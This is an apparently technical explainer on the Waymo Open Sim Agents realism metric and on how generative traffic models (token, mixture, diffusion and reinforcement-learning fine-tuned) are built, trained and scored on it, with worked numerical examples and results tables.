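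The evaluation then looks up the bin of each recorded value and combines the probabilities in a geometric mean. In Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *Supplementary Material for RLFTSim*, the mean for feature $j$ runs over all pairs $(a,t)$ of a scored road user and a valid time step, a set called $V$:

$$m_j=\left(\prod_{(a,t)\in V}\hat P_{j,a}\left(k^*_{j,a,t}\right)\right)^{1/|V|}$$

where $k^*_{j,a,t}$ is the bin of the recorded value. The result is a likelihood between 0 and 1. Although entrants simulate up to 128 road users, this calculation covers only the AV and up to eight others that Waymo has marked for prediction. The rest affect the score indirectly, for example when a scored car hits one of them.

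The scoring code builds a single histogram per road user from the values at all 80 time steps of all rollouts, according to Cornelisse's step-by-step account in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. Ahmadi and colleagues also average over time in their formula. Montali and colleagues explain that a separate histogram for each time step would require a model to reproduce each behaviour at exactly the right moment. Waymo's task page, however, describes an approximation "at each step for each object", which suggests separate histograms.

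Suppose a recorded car drives at 10 m/s for four seconds and then at 6 m/s for four seconds, while in all 32 rollouts the simulated car drives at 6 m/s first and then at 10 m/s. If the two speeds fall into different bins, the shared histogram has 2,560 values, half in each bin, so every recorded speed has a probability of about 0.5 and the speed likelihood is about 0.5. With a separate histogram for each step, the recorded speed would always fall into an empty bin, and the likelihood would be close to zero.

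Sharing a histogram also prevents a perfect copy of the recording from scoring 1. If all 32 rollouts repeat the recorded drive exactly, half the values are at 10 m/s and half at 6 m/s, so the likelihood is again 0.5. In general, the copy's likelihood is $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the recorded values over the bins, a measure of how widely they spread. Apart from the small effect of the pseudocount, this is the highest likelihood any set of rollouts can reach on that recording, and it is lower when the road user's speed varies more.

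If 24 of the 32 simulated cars stay at 10 m/s throughout and the other eight drive at 6 m/s from the start, the probabilities of the two bins are 0.75 and 0.25, and the geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.75\times0.25}$, or about 0.43. If all 32 cars stayed at 10 m/s, the bin for 6 m/s would contain only the pseudocount and the likelihood would fall below 0.01. An entry therefore loses little for spreading its rollouts somewhat unevenly, but a great deal when none of them reproduces something that happened.

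### Collisions and other yes-or-no features

The evaluation records a collision at most once per road user in each rollout, whether the contact lasts a tenth of a second or the full eight seconds. It treats leaving the road the same way. The histogram for each of these features has only two bins and 32 values.

Suppose a car collides in 2 of the 32 rollouts and did not collide in the recording. With a pseudocount of 0.1, the likelihood of the recorded outcome is

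$$\frac{30+0.1}{32+2\times0.1}=\frac{30.1}{32.2}\approx0.93$$

If the car did collide in the recording, the likelihood with the same 32 rollouts is 2.1/32.2, or about 0.07. So an entry that never produces collisions does best in scenes without a recorded collision and very badly in the rare scenes with one.

The published collision scores can't have been computed with a pseudocount of 0.1, however. With that value, even a perfect result would score 32.1/32.2, or 0.997, but the logged oracle, which copies the recorded future 32 times, has a collision likelihood of 1.000. A car that collided in every rollout would score 0.003, but the random baseline has 0.000. Both published scores fit a much smaller pseudocount. Emerge Lab's independent reimplementation of the scoring, documented in *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark*, uses 0.001 for yes-or-no features.

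Lowering the pseudocount from 0.1 to 0.001 hardly matters in the example with two collisions, where the likelihood changes only from 0.935 to 0.937. It matters more when an entry fails completely on one road user. Suppose a scene has nine scored road users. Eight never collide in the simulation or the recording, and the ninth collides in all 32 rollouts but not in the recording. The geometric mean for the scene is about 0.52 with a pseudocount of 0.1 and about 0.32 with 0.001.

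### The weights

The last step is a weighted mean of the feature likelihoods, averaged over all $N$ scenes:

$$\text{realism score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}w_j\,m_{i,j}$$

The version that Montali and colleagues printed also divides by $M$, the number of features. This must be a mistake, because the weights are already meant to add up to one. With the extra division, the logged oracle would score 0.08, but its published score is 0.722. The error has spread to later work, including *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

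Montali and colleagues also state that collisions and road departures have twice the weight of the other features, to promote safety. If the nine weights add up to one, the seven ordinary features should each have a weight of 1/11 and the other two 2/11 each. The logged oracle would then score 0.729, slightly above the total in the paper. Weights of 0.09 and 0.18 reproduce all 13 of the paper's totals to within rounding. They add up to 0.99, so someone probably rounded 1/11 down to 0.09. This lowers every score by one percent and doesn't affect the ranking.

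The same method works less well for 2024. *BehaviorGPT* (2024), which presents a generative traffic model, reports feature scores for a baseline that continues each road user's motion in a straight line. The baseline's total of 0.3985 fits the 2024 weights in the table, but other combinations of weights could produce the same number. The main reason to trust these weights is that they match Pei and colleagues' 2025 list, except that the 2025 list moves 0.05 from the distance to the road edge to the new traffic-light feature.

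Between 2023 and 2024, the combined weight of collisions and road departures rose from 0.36 to 0.50, while the combined weight of the four motion features fell from 0.36 to 0.20. Road users rarely collide or leave the road in the recordings, so most entries have high likelihoods on the features that gained weight. Applying the 2024 weights to the 2023 winner's feature scores raises its total from 0.645 to about 0.722, with no change in the simulated traffic. The logged oracle, by coincidence, also scored 0.722 under the 2023 weights.

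### Results of the first contest

The 2023 contest ran from 16 March to 23 May and received 24 test submissions from ten teams. The table lists results from Montali and colleagues for some of these entries, Waymo's baselines, and Joint-MultiPath++, which arrived after the contest closed. Wayformer is a forecasting model that predicts several possible paths for each road user.

| Entry | Realism score | minADE (metres) |
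|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 0.155 | 50.71 |
| Constant velocity | 0.287 | 7.92 |
| Wayformer, 10 updates a second, identical rollouts | 0.338 | 6.82 |
| Wayformer, 10 updates a second, varied rollouts | 0.421 | 5.76 |
| Joint-MultiPath++ | 0.533 | 2.05 |
| Wayformer, 2 updates a second, identical rollouts | 0.575 | 2.50 |
| MTR+++ | 0.608 | 1.68 |
| MVTE (winner) | 0.645 | 1.67 |
| Logged oracle | 0.722 | 0.00 |

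The random agent puts all the road users within a few tens of centimetres of one point near the AV, so they collide constantly. It still scores 0.155, and more than 40 percent of this comes from time to collision, where its likelihood is 0.734. The logged oracle reaches only 0.881 on the same feature. The gap is probably small because many road users aren't following anyone, in the recording or in the simulation, so the feature provides little information about them.

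In the constant-velocity baseline, every road user continues at their last recorded speed and heading, even where the road bends or the light is red. Adding random noise to these paths raises the score from 0.287 to 0.324. Wayformer, with ten updates a second, scores 0.338 if all 32 rollouts follow each road user's most probable path, and 0.421 if they sample from several possible paths. Variety raises the score because a model that repeats one future leaves the histogram bins for other futures empty.

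The ranking by realism score also differs from the ranking by minADE. Joint-MultiPath++ came closer to the recorded paths than Wayformer did with two updates a second, but it had a lower realism score. Its collision likelihood was only 0.567, compared with 0.870 for Wayformer.

A simulator that matched human behaviour perfectly would score below the logged oracle's 0.722, which Montali and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit. Without access to the recorded future, it would spread its 32 rollouts over everything drivers might do in a scene, while the oracle concentrates on what they did. The gap between the winner and the oracle therefore overstates how far the winner was from perfect realism, by an unknown amount.

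### Why more frequent updates made a model worse

Wayformer scored 0.575 for realism when it updated twice a second, predicting a path, following it for half a second, and then predicting again from the new situation. With ten updates a second, as the 2023 rules required, the same model scored 0.338. Its off-road likelihood dropped from 0.866 to 0.305 and its collision likelihood from 0.870 to 0.449.

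More frequent updates should help a driver react sooner, but they also give Wayformer's errors more chances to build up. Wayformer was trained in open loop, on recordings in which the history is always what real road users did. In the simulation, its input soon consists of its own earlier output. A small error puts the car in a position slightly unlike those in the training data, which makes the next prediction a little worse. Over eight seconds, this cycle repeats 80 times at ten updates a second and 16 times at two.

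This put the rules and the score in conflict. An entrant with a model trained in open loop could score much higher by updating less often, but its simulated drivers would then respond more slowly to the AV. MTR+++, which came close behind the winning team, updated only once every two seconds and did not separate the AV from the traffic. Only the winning team trained its model in closed loop, so that the model learned to cope with its own errors. The team's final entry, MVTE, picked one of three trained versions of the model at random for each rollout, which made the futures more varied and raised the score from 0.636 to 0.645.

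### Changes to the scoring since 2023

Waymo first corrected the scoring in December 2023 to detect collisions and road departures more accurately. Most scores went up. The results above use the corrected version, V1, but the official ranking of the 2023 contest still uses the older one, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)*.

In March 2024 Waymo made four more changes. It smoothed the estimates of speed and acceleration, improved the detection of road departures around overpasses, and adjusted the bins of the histograms. It also replaced the rectangular boxes in the collision test with capsules, which have rounded ends. When two cars pass very close, the corners of their boxes can overlap even though the cars don't touch, and capsules reduce these false collisions.

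Smoothing matters because the evaluation calculates speed and acceleration from positions a tenth of a second apart. If one recorded position is wrong by 5 centimetres, the speed is off by 0.5 m/s and the acceleration by up to 10 m/s², which is greater than the deceleration in most emergency stops. Such noise scatters the recorded accelerations over many bins, which may be why even the logged oracle had an acceleration likelihood of 0.330 in 2023.

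The 2025 version added the traffic-light feature and restricted time to collision to vehicles. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) describes a violation as a vehicle passing through an intersection while its signal is red. Most signal states in WOMD are missing or unknown, so the feature presumably misses many violations.

To compare older entries with newer ones, researchers have to recalculate the scores. *RLFTSim* (2026), which presents a method for improving traffic models after their initial training, applies the 2025 weights to results from all years. Earlier results have no traffic-light score, so the comparison assumes a perfect 1 for every model. If a model would have earned 0.98, this adds 0.001 to its total, which is about the size of the differences between leading models. In one of their tests, Ahmadi and colleagues report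 0.7818 for their method and 0.7810 for the strongest alternative.

Under the 2025 scoring, Pei and colleagues reached 0.7858, the highest score on the leaderboard when they submitted. Ahmadi and colleagues calculated a score of 0.829 for the logged oracle on a fifth of the validation scenes. On a different selection of scenes, Emerge Lab found a similar upper limit of 0.833, and a score of 0.497 for cars that choose their actions at random. The random baseline in 2023 scored only 0.155, partly because the weights were different and partly because it moved every agent to the same spot, while Emerge Lab's cars start from their real positions. Because random driving now scores so high, a score of 0.78 is less impressive than it would be if random driving scored near zero.

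### Generating the whole scene

In the sim agents task, every simulation starts from a recorded situation. To test an AV in other situations, a developer must also create new starting points. Waymo's *Scenario Generation* challenge adds this step to the task.

Here the model receives the map, the past states of the traffic signals, one second of the AV's own track, and the number of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists to create. It has to generate their positions, sizes and motion. It produces 32 versions of each scene, each with all 91 time steps, including the second of history that the sim agents task provides as input. The counts include only road users visible at the present moment, so this task doesn't require later arrivals either.

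The evaluation of generated scenes uses the same features as the sim agents task but needs different histograms. In the sim agents task, each simulated road user is compared with its counterpart in the recording. Road users in a generated scene have no such counterparts, since they might be placed anywhere. The evaluation therefore pools the values for all the road users in a scene into collective distributions and scores the recorded values against those. If a recording has one fast car and one slow car, a generated scene gets the same credit for speed whichever of its cars is the fast one. This is fair to the entrants, but it makes the test less strict, since it doesn't check whether the right road user shows the right behaviour.

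This challenge also relies on entrants to ignore part of the test data. The test files contain one second of history for every road user, which would reveal most of the answer. Waymo says it checks the results for signs of copying and may disqualify entries.

### The benchmark in 2026

Waymo held no formal contest in 2026, but its leaderboards remain open and use the 2025 scoring. Every 30 days, an entrant can submit three times to the sim agents test set and six times to the scenario generation test set.

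Researchers who want more frequent feedback can calculate the score themselves on the validation scenes, for which Waymo publishes the recorded futures. Emerge Lab's scoring code runs on graphics processors and is about 30 to 100 times as fast as Waymo's. It takes less than a minute to simulate and score 100 scenes, so a team can follow the realism score throughout training. However, Emerge Lab's agents are given a destination for each road user, while entrants in Waymo's challenge have to infer destinations from one second of movement, so Emerge Lab's scores are not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

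## How generative traffic models are built and trained

Most of the highest-scoring sim agents work much like language models, which build text by repeatedly picking the next word from a fixed vocabulary. These next-token traffic models pick the next half-second of movement for every road user, move everyone and repeat. The best known is SMART, published in 2024, and many later entries reuse its neural network. Other sim agents are mixture models, which describe a road user's next movement as a weighted set of possible paths, or diffusion models, which turn random noise into trajectories in small steps. For next-token and mixture models, the realism score now depends less on which design is used than on the training, particularly on whether it prepares the model for its own errors.

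### One step of simulation

Consider again the driver 20 metres behind the AV, with both cars travelling at 10 m/s. A next-token model simulates the next half-second as follows:

1. The network converts the map into lists of numbers, one for each piece of lane line, road edge or crosswalk about 5 metres long.
2. It does the same for the recent movements of each road user, and combines them with information about the nearby map and the other road users.
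3. For each road user, it outputs a probability for every motion token in the vocabulary.
4. The program draws one token for each road user at random, according to these probabilities.
5. It moves everyone accordingly, and the new positions become part of the input for the next step.

Sixteen of these steps make up the eight seconds the benchmark requires. Repeating the process with different random draws gives the 32 rollouts.

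Each motion token is a short movement. For a car at 10 m/s, one half-second token might be 5 metres straight ahead. Another might be 4.7 metres, for braking at about 2.5 m/s², and a third might drift slightly to the left, as at the start of a lane change. Researchers take the tokens from recordings. In a common method, k-disk clustering, they pick a recorded half-second movement at random as a token, discard the others that end in nearly the same place, and repeat until the vocabulary is full. *UniMM* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,024 motion tokens for SMART, and some later models built on SMART use 2,048.

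The network combines information through attention, which calculates how much each element of the scene should influence every other. *BehaviorGPT* uses three kinds of attention, which connect a road user to its own past, to the nearby map and to its neighbours. When its developers, Zhou and colleagues, removed the connections between neighbours, the model's realism score on the validation scenes fell from 0.735 to 0.666. Its collision likelihood, a score for which higher is more realistic, fell from 0.94 to 0.70 because each simulated road user moved without information about the others.

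### The likelihood and the training loss

The procedure corresponds to a formula for the probability of a joint future. If $k_t^n$ is the token of road user $n$ at step $t$, $s_{<t}$ is everything that happened before that step, and $c$ is the map and the initial second of history, then

$$p(S_{1:T}\mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{n=1}^{N}\pi_\theta\left(k_t^n\mid s_{<t},\,c\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the network, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Within a step, each road user's token is independent of the others', so road users coordinate only from one step to the next, as in the closed-loop merge described earlier. This independence also suits the benchmark's requirement to keep the AV separate, because a developer can replace the AV's token with the output of real driving software.

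The independence assumption is reasonable only if the steps are short, because a driver who has just begun a token can't respond to other drivers until the token ends. *RLFTSim* lists this reduced responsiveness among its limitations. Lin and colleagues consider half a second consistent with how quickly people respond in traffic.

To train the network, researchers convert each recording into tokens and minimise the cross-entropy loss:

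$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta\left(\hat k_t^{\,n}\mid \hat s_{<t},\,c\right)$$

The hats mark recorded values. A recorded token adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the network gave it only 0.01. If 30 percent of drivers in some situation pull out to overtake, the average loss is lowest when the network gives overtaking a probability of 30 percent. In principle, then, this training teaches the right frequencies, at least for the mined scenes in the dataset. It is also efficient, because the recorded past is known at every step and the network can learn from all the steps of a recording in parallel.

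### Longer steps and better vocabularies

A model that predicts a tenth of a second at a time can achieve a low loss without learning much about traffic. At 10 m/s, a car moves 1 metre in a tenth of a second. If it begins to brake at 2.5 m/s², its next movement is about 1.25 centimetres shorter, so copying the last movement is nearly always a good prediction. Over a full second, braking shortens the movement by 1.25 metres, and the network has to take account of the car in front to predict that.

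BehaviorGPT therefore predicts a patch of several time steps at once. On the validation scenes, the realism score was 0.678 with patches of a tenth of a second, 0.727 with half a second and 0.734 with one second. Longer patches also meant less frequent updates, so Zhou and colleagues then kept the one-second patches and varied only how often the model updated. On the test scenes, the score was 0.741 when the model used the whole patch before predicting again, 0.747 when it used half and 0.734 when it used a fifth. Infrequent updates make the simulated drivers react late, while very frequent updates make their movements unstable.

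BehaviorGPT won the 2024 contest with a score of 0.7473 and only 3 million parameters. GUMP, with 523 million, scored 0.7431. SMART, with 7 million, scored 0.7591 under the same version of the metric, though it isn't in BehaviorGPT's table of contest results. Enlarging SMART to 101 million parameters raised its score only to 0.7614.

TrajTok, an entry in the 2025 contest, keeps SMART's network but changes the vocabulary. A vocabulary taken only from recordings has gaps where the data is thin. It might include a sharp swerve to the left, for example, but not the same swerve to the right. TrajTok uses rules to fill these gaps. It also changes the loss to give partial credit to tokens close to the recorded one. Ordinary cross-entropy treats all wrong tokens the same, whether they end 10 centimetres from the recorded position or in the opposite lane.

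### Mixture models

A mixture model has no fixed list of movements. For each road user, it predicts a few possible paths, called components, with a probability for each and an estimate of how far the real path might deviate from it:

$$\pi_\theta(Y\mid X)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_\theta(k\mid X)\,m_\theta(Y\mid k,X)$$

Here $X$ is the scene so far, $Y$ is the road user's upcoming path, $q_\theta$ gives the probability of component $k$, and $m_\theta$ is the distribution of paths within that component. For the driver behind the AV, one component might represent braking and another overtaking.

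Training corrects only the path of the component closest to the recording. If the recorded driver braked, the braking path moves closer to what that driver did, and the probability of braking rises. Correcting every component's path would pull them all towards the average of braking and overtaking, which would straddle two lanes.

The 2023 contest winner used this method. *Multiverse Transformer* (Wang, Zhao and Yi, 2023) describes the winner's basic version, MVTA, which has 64 components, each a one-second path. The simulation follows the chosen path for a tenth of a second, discards the rest and predicts again. Always following the most probable path gave accurate but repetitive traffic. Picking at random among the few most probable paths gave more variety but sometimes made cars drift or move unnaturally, so MVTA picks at random only at intervals. Penalising collisions during training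 did not improve the realism score in a preliminary test.

Lin and colleagues show that a next-token model is a special case of a mixture model, in which each component is a single fixed movement and the network learns only the probabilities. This let them compare the designs under matching conditions. A next-token model has to round a car's position to the nearest item in its vocabulary, whereas other mixture models can place the car exactly. But if the components are free to move, it is hard to train the network to pick the best of many similar paths. The realism score fell from 0.741 with 6 free components to 0.736 with 16. When each component instead had to stay near its own typical movement, called an anchor, the score kept rising as the number of components grew to 2,048.

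### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate several seconds of movement for all road users together. In training, researchers add random noise to recorded trajectories, and the network learns to remove it. To generate traffic, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly until plausible trajectories remain.

A closely related method, flow matching, has simpler mathematics. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, use it in their model CNeVA. If $y$ is the recorded movement and $\epsilon$ is random noise, the network receives a blend of the two and has to predict the direction from the movement to the noise:

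$$x_s=(1-s)\,y+s\,\epsilon,\qquad v=\epsilon-y$$

Suppose the recorded movement is 5 and the noise is 1. Halfway between them the blend is 3, and the correct direction is −4. Generation runs backwards from $s=1$ to $s=0$, subtracting a fraction of the predicted direction at each step. CNeVA takes ten steps. A network that had learned only this example would turn the noise 1 into the movement 5. With many recordings, different starting noise leads to different movements.

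Versatile Behavior Diffusion (VBD) adds noise to accelerations and turning rates instead of positions. A motion model then converts these into paths, so a simulated car can't slide sideways. Waymo's SceneDiffuser saves computation by spreading the removal of noise over the simulation. Each simulation step removes some noise from the whole sequence, leaving the next moment nearly free of noise and later moments noisier. SceneDiffuser can also fill in missing parts of a scene, including the starting positions of cars.

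Developers can easily steer diffusion models by pushing the trajectories in a chosen direction at each noise-removal step, for example towards a near miss. However, Lu and colleagues note that pushing too hard makes the traffic unrealistic. Because these models generate several seconds at once, the road users can respond to the AV only when the model starts again from the new situation. On the 2024 version of the benchmark, SceneDiffuser scored 0.703 and VBD 0.720, well below BehaviorGPT and SMART. Much of VBD's shortfall against BehaviorGPT came from cars leaving the road.

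### How small errors grow

All these models can accumulate errors when they continue from their own output if they learn only from recordings, as Wayformer did in the 2023 tests. Zhou and colleagues show a BehaviorGPT car that slowly drifts off the road during a rollout.

The more steps a model takes, the more chances it has to make an error that affects later steps. Suppose that at each step a model has a 1 percent chance of putting the car in a position unlike anything in its training data, and that everything it does afterwards is wrong. On average, about 8 percent of steps would be wrong with 16 steps of half a second, and 32 percent with 80 steps of a tenth of a second. These figures are a worst case, because real models can recover from some of their errors, but they help explain why half-second tokens and one-second patches do better than predictions at every tenth of a second.

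The remedy is to train the network on pasts that contain errors, paired with what a driver should do next. Token models get such examples as a side effect of converting recorded movements into tokens. Suppose a recorded car moves 5.2 metres every half-second, and the vocabulary has only straight movements of 5 and 5.5 metres. The conversion program first picks 5 metres, which leaves the car 20 centimetres short. From there it picks 5.5 metres, which brings the car closest to its recorded position. The network therefore learns to correct a small error. Lin and colleagues call such examples closed-loop samples, and devised a way to produce them for mixture models too.

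They then used 2,048 components and half-second predictions to test how much these samples matter. The table gives the 2024 version of the realism score on 150 validation scenes.

| Type of model | Trained on unmodified recordings | Trained on closed-loop samples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tokens | 0.667 | 0.759 |
| Continuous paths near each anchor | 0.736 | 0.767 |

The table suggests that token models had been scoring higher than mixture models mainly because of the training samples, since without them the token model did much worse than the mixture model. Many researchers had credited the token models' large vocabularies. The 0.008 difference in the right-hand column could be partly chance because there were so few scenes, but Lin and colleagues found a similar advantage for continuous paths on the full test set (0.7675 against 0.7621).

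Closed-loop samples can also leak information about the future. Lin and colleagues' six-component model predicts four seconds ahead. When they built its training histories by choosing, at each step, the path that best matched the next four seconds of the recording, those histories contained hints of what the driver was about to do. The network learned to rely on these hints, which don't exist in simulation, and the score fell from 0.741 to 0.738. Matching only the next half-second removed the hints and raised the score to 0.762.

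### Fine-tuning in closed loop

Rounding to the nearest token produces only small errors, which may differ from those a model makes. Closest Among Top-K (CAT-K) fine-tuning uses the model's own behaviour instead. It runs a trained SMART model on the training scenes and, at each step, picks whichever of the model's $K$ most probable tokens ends closest to the recording. The network then learns to output the token that would best bring the car back to the recorded path.

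If the model could sample freely, the simulated driver behind the AV might overtake it even though the recorded driver stayed behind. The recorded path would then be behind the AV, and the training example would teach a car that has just overtaken to drop back. With CAT-K, the simulated car still makes errors typical of the model, but it stays close enough to the recorded path that moving back toward it is a useful training target.

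*Learning Rollout from Sampling* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAT-K raised the small SMART model's score from 0.7591 to 0.7687 on the 2024 version. This is four times the gain from enlarging SMART to 101 million parameters. Lin and colleagues' best mixture model scored almost the same, 0.7684, with 4 million parameters.

Fine-tuning doesn't eliminate the problem. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* reports that collisions and other abnormal behaviour still became more frequent as a CAT-K rollout went on. The model also can't learn much from this method about situations far from the recording, because the method is designed to keep rollouts close to it.

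### Using the realism score as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from a reward instead of from a correct answer. The training program generates several rollouts of a scene, scores them, and makes the tokens in the better rollouts more probable. The model can therefore learn from situations it has created itself, even if no recording shows what to do in them. The difficulty is choosing a reward for driving like a person.

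SMART-R1, by Pei and colleagues, uses the realism score itself as the reward, in a round of reinforcement learning between two rounds of supervised fine-tuning. *RLFTSim* does the same with a different way of assigning credit. The benchmark gives one score to a whole set of rollouts, which doesn't reveal which of them were good. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore calculate the score again with each rollout left out. If $R_{-i}$ is the score without rollout $i$, and there are $N$ rollouts, its reward is

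$$r_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_{-j}-R_{-i}$$

Suppose a scene has four rollouts, and the set scores 0.76 without A, 0.78 without B, 0.78 without C and 0.80 without D. Each rollout's leave-one-out reward is the average of these scores, 0.78, minus the score without that rollout. A gets +0.02 because the set scores worse without it, D gets −0.02, and B and C get zero. Scoring each rollout on its own is simpler but very noisy, because each histogram is built from a single rollout. The variance of the leave-one-out reward falls with the square of the number of rollouts, while the variance of the simpler reward hardly falls.

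Ahmadi and colleagues fine-tuned the same SMART model with several rewards and tested each version on the full validation set. The standard error of each score is about 0.0003.

| Reward | Realism score |
|---|---|
| None (SMART before fine-tuning) | 0.7804 |
| Avoiding collisions and road departures | 0.7786 |
| Closeness to the recorded path | 0.7801 |
| Realism score of each rollout alone | 0.7821 |
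| Realism score, leave-one-out | 0.7830 |

Rewarding closeness to the recording didn't help. Once a simulated car is in danger, returning quickly to the recorded path may be wrong. Rewarding only safety lowered the score, mainly on the features that measure how cars follow the road. The leave-one-out reward worked best, but it raised the score by only 0.0026, and some improvement is expected when a model is trained on the metric used to evaluate it. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that the score is only a proxy for realism, and that scores may be levelling off partly because of flaws in the metric.

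R1Sim, the model in *Learning Rollout from Sampling*, has a similar name to SMART-R1 but uses another reward. At each step, a road user earns more the closer it is to its recorded position, and the sign turns negative if it collides:

$$r=\pm\exp\left(-\alpha\,\lvert S-y\rvert\right)$$

where $S$ is the simulated state, $y$ the recorded one and $\alpha$ a constant. This has an odd side effect. For a car that collides, the penalty shrinks as the car gets further from its recorded path, so a crash far from the recording costs less than one close to it.

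R1Sim also samples from a larger set of tokens when the model is less certain, as measured by the entropy of its probabilities. The set nominally ranges from 16 to 80 tokens, but the published formula can't give fewer than 48 because entropy is never negative. The model therefore explores a good deal even when only one action is sensible. On the 2024 version of the benchmark, R1Sim raised SMART's score from 0.7591 to 0.7675. It added only 0.0001 to the score of a model already trained with CAT-K, so the two methods seem to correct largely the same errors.

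### Agents that learn from each other

Self-play trains driving agents without recorded driving behaviour. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, put up to 64 copies of one small network into each WOMD scene. Each copy started at a recorded road user's initial position and had to reach that road user's final position. It earned 1 point for arriving and lost 0.75 for each collision or road departure. At first the agents drove at random and crashed constantly. After a day of training on a single graphics processor, they reached their destinations in 99.8 percent of cases on 10,000 new scenes. On average, 0.44 percent of the agents in a scene collided and 0.31 percent left the road.

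Cornelisse and colleagues contrast this with BehaviorGPT and VBD, whose road users collide in 5 to 6 percent of scenes and leave the road in 6 to 12 percent. They argue that engineers waste time working out whether a simulated crash comes from a fault in the AV or in the traffic. The comparison favors self-play, though, because its agents receive their destinations from the recording and disappear on arrival, which leaves fewer cars to hit.

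The reward does not favour human-like driving. An agent can accelerate hard, cut a corner or leave a 20-centimetre gap without penalty, as long as it reaches its destination without a collision. If all the agents are copies of the same network, they may also learn to rely on conventions that no human driver follows. An AV tested among them would encounter few careless drivers, and many of the drivers it did encounter might behave unlike people.

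Some researchers therefore use human data to guide self-play. In 2024, Cornelisse and Vinitsky penalised agents for departing from a model trained on recordings. SPACeR, published in 2026, trains agents by self-play but also rewards them for movements to which a trained next-token model gives a high probability. The developer has to choose how strong to make the penalty or reward. Agents may drive safely but strangely if it is weak, and they pick up the imitation model's faults if it is strong.

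### Causes the recording car could not see

A model that imitates recordings perfectly can still learn the wrong causes of drivers' behavior. Suppose a car ahead of Waymo's car brakes for a pedestrian whom a van hides from Waymo's sensors. The recording includes the braking but not the pedestrian. A model trained on many such recordings may learn that drivers sometimes stop for no reason, and its simulated cars will stop on an empty road.

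*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (June 2026) presents CRAFT, a method intended to correct such behaviour without retraining the traffic model. The model first generates many rollouts. Rules then label each movement as normal or as abnormal, for example because it leads to a collision, a road departure or a traffic violation, and a second network learns to predict these labels. During simulation, this network scores up to 32 candidate tokens for each road user, and CRAFT raises the probability of those with better scores.

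CRAFT reduced the share of scenes with a collision from 15.7 to 10.8 percent for a CAT-K model, and the share with a traffic violation from 36.5 to 26.6 percent. Both changes bring the simulation closer to the recordings, where the rates are 5.2 and 20.7 percent. But the realism score dropped from 0.765 to 0.719, far more than any of the fine-tuning methods raised it. The researchers suggest that the score favours similarity to recordings whose context is incomplete.

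The paper's own figures suggest a loss of variety as a further explanation. Before the correction, a rollout was 3.9 metres from the recorded path on average, and the best of the 32 was 2.0 metres away. With CRAFT, the average improved to 3.5 metres but the best worsened to 3.3. The 32 rollouts must therefore have become nearly identical, which the realism score penalises heavily. The experiment also doesn't show that hidden causes produced the abnormal behaviour, since CRAFT suppresses a collision or a sudden stop whatever its origin. Researchers could test this by comparing scenes in which the recording car had a clear view with scenes in which it did not.

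### Steering the traffic

A developer may want to put a particular kind of driver behind the AV, such as an impatient one, rather than wait for the model to produce one by chance. CNeVA (July 2026) has four controls for each road user: safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. Lu and colleagues score every recorded road user on each of these, relative to what is normal for the scene, and train the network to generate trajectories that match the four scores. In simulation, the developer sets the scores directly.

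A higher value on the speed control is meant to produce slower driving, but an early version of the model did this by bringing 76 percent of the road users to a standstill. In the final version, the steered road users kept about 95 percent of their recorded speed. The safety control also works, but the control for staying on the road works by only one of three measures, and by another it slightly increases road departures. Even with selection from 128 candidates, CNeVA scored 0.7145 on the 2025 version of the benchmark, and its cars leave the road far more often than the recorded cars do.

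Ahmadi and colleagues control where a road user goes instead of how it drives. They fine-tuned their model to head for a given point, and the share of road users that missed it fell from 16.6 to 9.2 percent. The realism score fell only slightly, from 0.7830 to 0.7819. Specifying a destination seems to reduce realism much less than specifying a driving style, although the two models differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison.

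### Where the leading models stand

The table lists results on the test set under the 2025 weights, from papers published up to July 2026. Ahmadi and colleagues calculated the scores in the third column, assuming that no simulated vehicle runs a red light. The scores in the fourth column come from Lu and colleagues and include the traffic-light feature, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

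| Model | Method | Without traffic lights | With traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLFTSim | SMART, rewarded with the realism score | 0.7867 | – |
| TrajTok | SMART with a new vocabulary and loss | 0.7861 | 0.7852 |
| CAT-K | SMART, fine-tuned in closed loop | 0.7856 | – |
| SMART-R1 | SMART, rewarded with the realism score | – | 0.7855 |
| UniMM | Mixture model | 0.7839 | – |
| SMART, retrained | Next-token model | 0.7824 | – |
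| SMART, original entry | Next-token model | 0.7755 | – |
| BehaviorGPT | One-second patches | 0.7637 | – |
| MVTE | Mixture model, 2023 winner | 0.7469 | – |
| VBD | Diffusion model | 0.7375 | – |
| CNeVA | Flow matching, with controls | – | 0.7145 |

RLFTSim has the highest score but is not clearly the best model. TrajTok, which appears in both columns, scores 0.0009 lower when the traffic-light feature is counted. With the same drop, RLFTSim would score 0.7858, the same score Pei and colleagues report for SMART-R1 in their own paper. The scores of RLFTSim, TrajTok and CAT-K are within 0.0011 of each other, and all three models, like SMART-R1, start from SMART's network.

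These gaps are also small compared with the effects of ordinary training choices. Ahmadi and colleagues retrained SMART before fine-tuning it, and retraining alone raised its score by 0.0069, more than the 0.0043 that their reinforcement learning then added. R1Sim beat SMART's published test score by 0.0084, but on the validation scenes it beat the researchers' own SMART baseline by only 0.0029. A new method can therefore look two or three times as effective as it is if its developers compare it with an old leaderboard entry instead of their own retrained version.

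## What the realism score rewards and what it overlooks

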